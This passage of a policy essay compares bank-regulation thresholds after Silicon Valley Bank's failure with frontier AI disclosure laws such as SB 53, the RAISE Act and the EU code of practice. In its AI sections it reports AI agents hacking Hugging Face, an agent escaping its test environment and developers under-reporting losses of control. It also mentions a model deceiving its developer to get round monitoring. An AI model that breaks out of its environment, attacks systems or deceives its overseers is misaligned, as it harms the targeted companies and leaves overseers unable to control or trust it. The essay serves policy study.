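The stricter rules depended on a bank's average assets over four quarters, so that a brief rise in deposits wouldn't change its duties. But when a bank grows fast, this average lags well behind its actual assets. At SVB's average growth rate, a bank's four-quarter average reaches $100 billion about four months after its actual assets do, when it already has about $121 billion. The Fed moved SVB into large-bank supervision in February 2021, but the bank's average assets did not pass $100 billion until June, when the transition periods for most of the new requirements began.

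| Requirement | Under the rules before 2018–19 | Under the rules that applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Large-bank supervision | At least three years earlier | From February 2021 |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020, then every year | 2024, then every two years |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | In full | A reduced version, from October 2023 |
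| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Deducted from capital from 2021 | SVB could leave them out, and did |

A transition of fixed length treats slow and fast banks very differently. If a bank crosses a threshold of size S, its assets multiply by G each year and a rule takes effect T years later, its size by then is:

S × G^T

| Annual growth | Assets one year after crossing $100 billion | Assets two and a half years after |
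|---|---|---|
| 5% | $105 billion | $113 billion |
| 20% | $120 billion | $158 billion |
| 72% | $172 billion | About $390 billion |

The delay matters little for the slow-growing bank, but the fast-growing one would be almost four times the threshold size before the Fed first tested it. SVB never became that large, because rising interest rates and a weaker technology sector led customers to withdraw money during 2022. It had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, and the Fed had never stress-tested it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes.

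### What the stricter rules would have changed

SVB had invested customers' deposits mainly in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

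The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover its expected net outflows during 30 days of stress. The Federal Reserve calculated that in February 2023 SVB would have had only 83 per cent of what the full version required, a shortfall of about $14 billion, but 102.5 per cent of what the reduced version required. Shortening the transition period would therefore not have exposed this weakness, because the reduced version that would have applied afterwards was too lenient.

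The full requirement would not have covered the run either, because an extra $14 billion is about a tenth of what customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw in two days. Its main benefit would have been early warning. SVB would have fallen below the legal minimum at the end of every month from March 2022 and would have had to publish its ratio each quarter, so managers, investors and supervisors would have had almost a year to react.

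The older capital rule would have deducted $1.9 billion in unrealised losses from SVB's capital at the end of 2022, reducing its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent. That would still have been well above the 7 per cent that SVB needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. The Fed's review concludes that stricter requirements would probably have made SVB more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

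Under the old system, SVB would have been subject to the full liquidity rule and the deduction because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure from the second quarter of 2020. Its size would not have triggered either one, since the size threshold for both was $250 billion. Foreign exposure had little to do with why the bank failed, so this second indicator would have caught it largely by luck. The Fed also acknowledges that SVB might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the rules.

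### What supervisors saw

Supervisors could demand improvements from a bank of any size, and they repeatedly told SVB to fix problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the number at peer banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. Yet supervisors rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year from 2017 to 2021.

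One common measure of liquidity risk was misleading in SVB's case because it counted "core" deposits as stable funding. SVB had plenty of these, but most were in large accounts above the deposit insurance limit. Customers with uninsured money have good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, and SVB's customers belonged to a close network of investors and start-ups.

In November 2021, the new large-bank team issued six findings on liquidity. It considered rating SVB's governance deficient, but decided with other Fed staff that it lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. Supervisors downgraded the rating in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to address its weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

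Supervisors also had a clear trigger. From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress tests, and it repeatedly failed them. Its managers were slow to arrange extra funding and adopted less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the shortfall. The shortfall broke a federal regulation and should have led supervisors to demand immediate action, but they accepted SVB's description of it as "operational". The rule was defined clearly enough to be a good threshold, but breaking it did not prompt the response it should have.

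The $100 billion threshold also weakened supervision of banks just below it, because supervisors became reluctant to add scrutiny before a bank reached it. Their scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that senior officials had worried about supervisors "pulling forward" large-bank standards to banks that had not reached the threshold. The Fed had no plan for moving SVB between the two supervisory systems and assembled the larger team only after the bank had crossed the threshold. Staff described a "cliff effect" between the two systems.

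### How much to blame the threshold

The 2023 review gives four causes of SVB's failure. It puts the failings of the bank's managers and directors first. The next two are that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and then did too little about those they found. The fourth is the Fed's looser approach after 2018, which includes the higher thresholds and pressure on supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. The review does not assign percentages to these causes and calls it "quite difficult" to separate them using a single event. In the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff also caution that they wrote with hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

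The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected in 2023 that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 changes. A more direct challenge came in September 2026, when Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced the first findings of an outside review by Starling, an advisory firm. Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It attributed their delay to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and to confusion over who could decide. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair of that period, had caused the delay.

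Both reviews are open to charges of political bias. Barr oversaw a review that criticised his predecessor's policy, and Bowman commissioned hers while she was loosening bank rules. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to "rewrite history". Warren had already asked for an outside inquiry into the Fed's choice of Starling, citing the firm's ties to Quarles. The Fed had not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

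The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. By March 2022, SVB had been under large-bank supervision for a year, so the threshold cannot easily explain why supervisors hesitated after that. This supports Starling's account of the final year. But Starling's finding is about the cause of the delay, and it does not contradict the 2023 calculations showing that the new rules required less of SVB, and later. The threshold probably delayed closer supervision by several years, and supervisors then wasted much of the time they had left.

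### Regulators want to move the lines again

Within weeks of SVB's failure, the White House asked regulators to restore the older rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets and to shorten the transition period after a bank crosses a threshold, according to KPMG's *Bank Regulatory Change* (2023). Most proposals since late 2025 would loosen the rules instead.

Bowman announced on 6 October 2026 that the Fed would consider raising its fixed dollar thresholds later in the year and then updating them every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis of an earlier version of the proposal, implies that the $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller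 of the Currency, has proposed raising its threshold for heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises federal rules.

Indexing is sensible for a bank that grows only as fast as the economy, because otherwise inflation alone would eventually push it over the threshold. But it doesn't address rapid growth. At SVB's pace, a bank would grow from $100 billion to $142 billion in about eight months, so supervisors would have lost that much more time.

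A March 2026 proposal addresses part of what happened at SVB. It would require banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets to include most unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale securities in their capital, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The requirement would be phased in over five years, which is longer than SVB took to triple in size and collapse.

### Scoring banks on several indicators

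Regulators judge the largest banks on more than size. The international method scores them on five things: size, links to other financial firms, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. American regulators also use a second method that includes reliance on short-term funding from financial markets and large institutions. A higher score means a larger capital surcharge, so a bank can reduce its requirement by becoming less complex or less connected to other financial firms, even if it stays the same size.

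The surcharge rises in steps of half a percentage point of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If a bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, moving up one step adds $5 billion to the capital it needs. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Fed proposed steps of a tenth of a point. That would reduce the jump to $1 billion. With smaller steps, the exact position of each threshold matters less, and banks have less reason to stop just below one. The same proposal would cut the scores, and Barr cast the Fed's only vote against it.

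A score might not have helped with SVB, because the global scores estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do, and SVB's most serious weakness was how easily it could fail. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The 2019 categories already used several indicators besides size. SVB crossed the threshold for short-term funding in December 2022, which would have brought it under the reduced liquidity rule ten months later. More indicators help only if one of them tracks the relevant danger and regulators respond quickly.

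### A fixed amount and a duty to report suspicion

Bank rules against money laundering combine a fixed threshold with a duty that depends on judgement. American banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), along with transactions they suspect involve crime.

The cash rule is easy to apply but also easy to evade. Someone with $45,000 in illegal cash can make five deposits of $9,000 on different days. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, and a bank that notices the pattern should file a suspicion report, so the duty to report suspicions covers some deposits that the cash rule misses. A lower threshold makes evasion harder. From March to September 2026, FinCEN required money-service businesses in parts of the south-western border region to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according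 to PolicyRisk. Staying below that threshold would take at least 46 transactions for $45,000, but the order also covered many people who were just cashing a pay cheque or sending money home.

The $10,000 figure dates from the 1970s and has never risen with inflation. Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the vast majority of reports under the law exist only because a transaction exceeded that amount, and that the Supreme Court accepted it as a mark of "abnormally large" transactions when $10,000 could buy two Corvettes. A threshold fixed in dollars therefore catches more ordinary behaviour each year, whereas one fixed in training compute tends to miss more capable models as methods improve.

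Suspicion reports can reveal crimes that involve no cash. ABA Banking Journal reported in September 2026 that reports under the law had flagged about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. But banks have a strong incentive to report too much. Suppose a report costs $200 in staff time and failing to report a real crime costs the bank $1 million in penalties. The bank would then save money on average by filing whenever it sees more than a one in 5,000 chance of crime, and most of its reports could be useless to the police.

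In June 2026, members of Congress made a similar complaint to FinCEN, writing that compliance cost the financial sector an estimated $59 billion a year and that banks focused on "liability mitigation" instead of finding criminals (Orrick, 2026). The signatories wanted higher reporting thresholds, so the estimate comes from one side of the argument. FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might raise the thresholds, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). FinCEN's pending reform would not change them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it would have banks concentrate on their main risks, on the understanding that they cannot detect every illicit transaction.

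### Thresholds for things that grow fast

In the margin formula, a phase-in has the same effect as the time needed to install safeguards, because the danger keeps growing until the protection is in place. SVB's assets doubled every 15 months while it was growing, and the Fed's first stress test would have come at least two and a half years after SVB crossed the threshold, long enough for two doublings at that rate. If an AI capability doubles every four months, a one-year phase-in allows three doublings, an eightfold increase.

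Lawmakers can shorten the phase-in, or start it at a lower threshold so that it ends near the level that worries them. If the phase-in had started at $50 billion, a bank growing like SVB would have had 15 months to prepare before it reached $100 billion. Lawmakers can also tie the deadline to growth, so that a bank or developer that doubles within a year has to comply sooner than one that takes ten years to double.

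Earlier deadlines would not have made the supervisors less reluctant to act. They had broad powers over banks of every size, their findings were accurate, and in the last months the bank was in breach of an explicit rule. Replacing the threshold with expert judgement would have left the same people waiting for more evidence. The Fed now sends senior officials a monthly report of unresolved concerns, and Bowman plans to name one person to lead supervision in each of five regions. Both measures make inaction visible after a fixed time, whatever the size of the bank.

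## Standing transparency and reporting duties in frontier AI law

Some AI developers now have standing duties to report, disclose or monitor that apply before anyone has shown a model to be dangerous, much as banks send regulators regular reports whether or not they are in trouble. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main example of a law imposing these duties. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union's duties have applied since August 2025.

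*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem that SB 53 addresses. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in poor policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A duty to disclose gives lawmakers evidence in the meantime.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model above the law's compute threshold. The law classifies those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large" and gives them more duties, according to the statute's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

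| Duty | Who has it | What sets it off | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Nothing further | Review every year, and publish material changes within 30 days |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Nothing further | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Nothing further | Always |
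| Allow staff to report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Nothing further | Always |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By the release date |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | An incident that meets the definition | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

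The first four duties apply all the time, while transparency reports and incident reports are required only after a particular event. A release is easy to identify, but it counts only if the developer makes the model available to outsiders for something other than development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company never needs a transparency report. The research prototype that drove most of the July attack on Hugging Face was such a model. The state would have learned about its risks only from the confidential summaries of internal use.

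Even the standing duties in SB 53 rely on thresholds. A large developer's framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards follow. The company therefore chooses its own capability thresholds, but it must publish them and do what it has promised.

The whistleblower rules protect staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These staff can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late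 amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify. An engineer who notices a faulty test environment while doing unrelated work might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no specified fine for failing to.

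### The high bar for a reportable incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either after unauthorised access to a model's weights or after a loss of control. The third is harm from a materialised "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it.

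OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53's deception clause might have applied if the agents had misled OpenAI in the way it describes. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the breach, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI also asked California to expand the law's safeguards, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

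The duty to report incidents needs its own danger threshold to define which events are serious enough to report. California set this threshold near the level of the catastrophe it wants to prevent. Suppose a developer has 80 incidents a year and one in 200 is catastrophic. If it had to report only the catastrophic ones, the state would receive one report every two and a half years, each after a disaster. Requiring reports of all incidents would produce one or two a week, which a small office could read.

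A lower threshold would lead to reports of trivial events, as it does with banks' reports of suspicious activity. But a needless incident report is much less of a burden than a needless pause, so lawmakers can set the reporting threshold well below the point of danger.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Rule | Deadline for incident reports | Outside checks | Status in December 2026 |
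|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | None required | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

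The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three American laws very similar in scope and substance, except for the Illinois audits. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which would have required someone to decide when a model was too dangerous. The governor required amendments that brought the law closer to California's disclosure rules. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois both require large developers to identify themselves to the state and pay towards the cost of oversight, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

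Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the law and its internal compliance controls. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes a narrower audit of compliance with the safety framework rules.

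On either description, the auditor checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do, not whether its models are safe. A company that promises little and keeps its word could pass. The audits also start late. The earliest possible audit is almost 18 months after the governor's signature, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow more than twentyfold in that time.

California's bill would also have required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

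The European Union gives its regulator more power. Developers of models with systemic risk can show they meet their duties under the AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each such model before releasing it. They also define risk tiers based mainly on capability, so the European duties contain thresholds as well.

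The code sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents than SB 53 does. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify to the extent that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear whether the duty covers the unreleased prototype, because the Act mainly concerns models that developers place on the European market.

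Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Little public evidence yet shows how the Commission uses these powers.

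### Why the scope threshold can be rough

Each of these laws still uses a threshold of training compute, combined with revenue in the American laws, to determine who has the duties. These are scope thresholds, so errors in them are less serious than errors in a threshold meant to mark danger.

If a rule wrongly covers a harmless developer, filing reports might cost the developer $2 million a year, whereas a three-month delay to a product that would have earned $100 million a month would cost it $300 million. A developer facing the delay has far more reason to dispute the classification, hide evidence or keep a model just below the threshold.

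A scope threshold also does less harm than a danger threshold when it misses a case it should catch. A developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs if a danger threshold misses the model, whereas a scope threshold that misses a developer deprives the state of information about one company while the others still report. The harm is smaller partly because the reporting duties themselves provide so little protection. A report does not block a dangerous request or protect a model's weights.

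California's legislators used the threshold to set the law's scope rather than to mark where danger begins. They wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. They also raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, again in response to opposition. The change did not make a company with $200 million in revenue any safer, so it would be hard to defend if the line were meant to measure danger. It was an ordinary decision about which companies could bear the cost of complying.

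In its yearly review of the law's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue thresholds meet these criteria fairly well.

The threshold can still leave out important developers. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computation at which SB 53's threshold is set, and the protein model ESM3 took about a hundredth. A developer that has trained only models of this size has none of the law's duties, so no duty can serve as a backup for another in its case.

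SB 53 partly closes this gap for companies that have trained at least one larger model. Its whistleblower chapter covers catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold. An employee could therefore report a dangerous small model distilled from a large one. The company would not have to report an incident involving that model, though the law encourages it to.

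More developers will come under these laws as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the American compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the compliance work grows more slowly than the number of models, because a company with ten frontier models needs only one framework, although it must publish a transparency report for each release. Lawmakers can adjust a scope threshold after they see who files reports, but they may not learn that a danger threshold was too high until something goes wrong.

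### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap

Anthropic voluntarily adopted regular disclosure when it dropped its promise to pause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The report covers all publicly available models. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

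Each report describes the ways a model could cause catastrophe, the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic must estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that competitors' models are just as risky, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe its efforts to win regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any report that relies heavily on this argument.

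GovAI considers Anthropic's reports more informative than the documents that usually accompany a new model, and says their content is broadly similar to what large developers must tell officials under SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic may therefore be publishing the kind of information that other companies give only to regulators.

Outside reviews are much rarer than the reports. Anthropic must arrange one only if a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the company has redacted so much of it that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases. In a full review, people with no financial stake in Anthropic receive an almost complete copy of the report, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its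 own procedures.

Although the reports need no trigger, mandatory outside review depends on the threshold Anthropic has found hardest to define. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this work and that it is treating outside review as an experiment. GovAI accepts that this may be true but thinks Anthropic could help such organisations form by committing to work with them. GovAI says the company will be "grading its own homework" until then.

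In February 2026, Anthropic's first Risk Report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company had not yet discovered that its classifiers were off on contractors' platforms, and it later had to raise the rating. An outside reviewer who read the report without inspecting the systems would probably have missed the gap too, because the report could include only what Anthropic knew. But because Anthropic had published a rating, it had something specific to correct, and readers could see the change.

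Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. By April 2026, it had met two goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful steps, but neither shows that the risk has fallen.

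California may not be able to enforce the promises in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something more severe than the statute does. Anthropic can therefore set ambitious public goals without risking a fine for missing them.

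### What disclosure changes when nobody has to act

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that SB 53 lets rules develop around demonstrated risks. Both arguments depend on the disclosed information being accurate and on somebody using it.

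Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) disputes the first assumption. The advocacy group points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Hugging Face case offers some support for this criticism. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October for more details about its models' security. Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by then but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

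The complaint's allegations remain untested, but if they are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents, and an investigation revealed the rest. OpenAI may also have reported some incidents confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, since SB 53 exempts those reports from public records requests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

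The reported claims in the lawsuit are public nuisance and unfair competition, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court order could matter much more because it could make OpenAI change how it tests models, which SB 53's disclosure duties do not require.

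Disclosure can still help in such a case because it records what a company claimed. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public. A published safety framework makes such an accusation easier to prove, because a court can compare the framework with the company's conduct. Publication also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. They might write "we apply appropriate monitoring" instead of "we monitor every internal test", which is easy to disprove after one lapse.

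Having accurate information does not always lead to a quick response. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had accurate information and waited to act. With a standing duty, no one has to decide in advance when a model is dangerous, but someone must eventually decide whether a particular report warrants action.

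A law can require a response without defining danger precisely, for instance by giving officials 30 days to answer each incident report in writing or by requiring the developer to explain what it changed. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers but sets no deadline and requires no action afterwards. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their view is informed but not entirely detached, because one member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

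The first official figures on SB 53 are due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. It will combine the reports and remove the companies' names. The totals will be hard to interpret because they depend on how many incidents developers report. If developers had 80 incidents every year but the share they reported rose from a third to 90 per cent, the published total would rise from 27 to 72 without any change in safety. Under the current definition of an incident, the Office might also report none for a year in which AI agents broke into a real company.

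## Proposals for oversight without a single danger point

California's reporting duties cover individual developers and the incidents their models cause. Some researchers think the worst harm could instead build up gradually from many AI systems, a danger that the first threshold-triggered rules did not claim to cover. Others accept that some dangers have a threshold but doubt that anyone will find it in time. Both concerns have led to proposals for oversight that doesn't depend on identifying a single danger point.

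### How harm could accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken economies and governments until they can no longer withstand a shock.

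Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Tests of individual systems could miss this process. Suppose AI causes ten units of new disruption a month, and institutions repair a fifth of the backlog each month. The backlog settles at 10/0.2, or 50 units. If exhausted institutions can repair only a twentieth each month, the backlog climbs towards 10/0.05, or 200 units. AI is causing no more new disruption than before, so an evaluator who examined only the AI systems would find no change.

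Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence gradually, without a sudden catastrophe. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. People would then lose their wages, their influence as customers and much of their leverage over the state.

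Efforts to protect people in one area can leave them weaker in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

In this scenario, every AI system may do exactly what its operator asks, so all of them could pass a test for dangerous abilities or disobedience. The harm also depends on how widely people use a model. It shifts little power if 1 per cent of companies use it to make decisions, and much more if 80 per cent do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore proposes managing much of this risk outside the developer, by focusing on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

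Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. People who lose their jobs may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. The objection is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss why resistance might fail. But neither account shows how strong resistance would be, and in the simple model the outcome depends entirely on the repair rate. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause sudden social conflict, which a regulator watching for slow decline might miss.

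Both accounts also reintroduce thresholds at the level of society. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors, share their data and detect when accumulated disruption approaches a critical level, but she leaves open how to set that level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They list the location of any tipping points as an open research question. Officials could measure some of these indicators fairly well without knowing which values should concern them.

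### Five proposals compared

| Proposal | Who acts | On what evidence | Trigger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-based regulation | A regulator of large developers | The company's activities as a whole | A level of spending that brings a company under the rules |
| Embedded evaluators and audits | Outsiders with access to staff, records and systems | Whether the company does what it claims | A major change or incident that prompts an extra review |
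| Stage reviews and monitoring | The developer's own staff | Tests before each stage, then the model's behaviour | An alarm level at which staff stop work |
| Safety cases | The developer argues its case, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it | A structured argument that the next step is safe | A limit on acceptable risk |
| Resilience | Governments, infrastructure operators and others exposed to harm | What leading models can already do | The first sign of a new ability, which shows how little time is left |

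The first four mainly address dangers that arise inside AI companies, and only resilience directly addresses the wider decline that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They think five to ten American companies are working at the frontier.

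One of their examples is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, almost certainly would not have covered it because it used too little training compute. They also ask what a compute rule should do if a large AI system discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a small model. The small model might owe its abilities to the large one but fall well below the threshold. If the rule covers the company, nobody has to settle such questions to decide whether the rule applies.

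A regulator could then examine dangers that are not properties of any model, such as sabotage by an insider or theft of research secrets. It could also examine unreleased systems, including the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The main objection to a spending threshold is that a small company could build a dangerous model without spending enough to reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law routinely uses imperfect proxies, and that rules for models and uses can fill gaps. This is a good answer for a law that mainly gathers information, which they consider the most important task for now, but it is weaker if no other law requires safeguards. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports the opposite concern among startups, which dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in state laws spare them the cost of compliance.

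Large developers could also belong to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules bind them by law. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one. Critics expect that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle companies. Supporters answer that a government agency would supervise it, and that members could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

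### Putting outsiders inside the company

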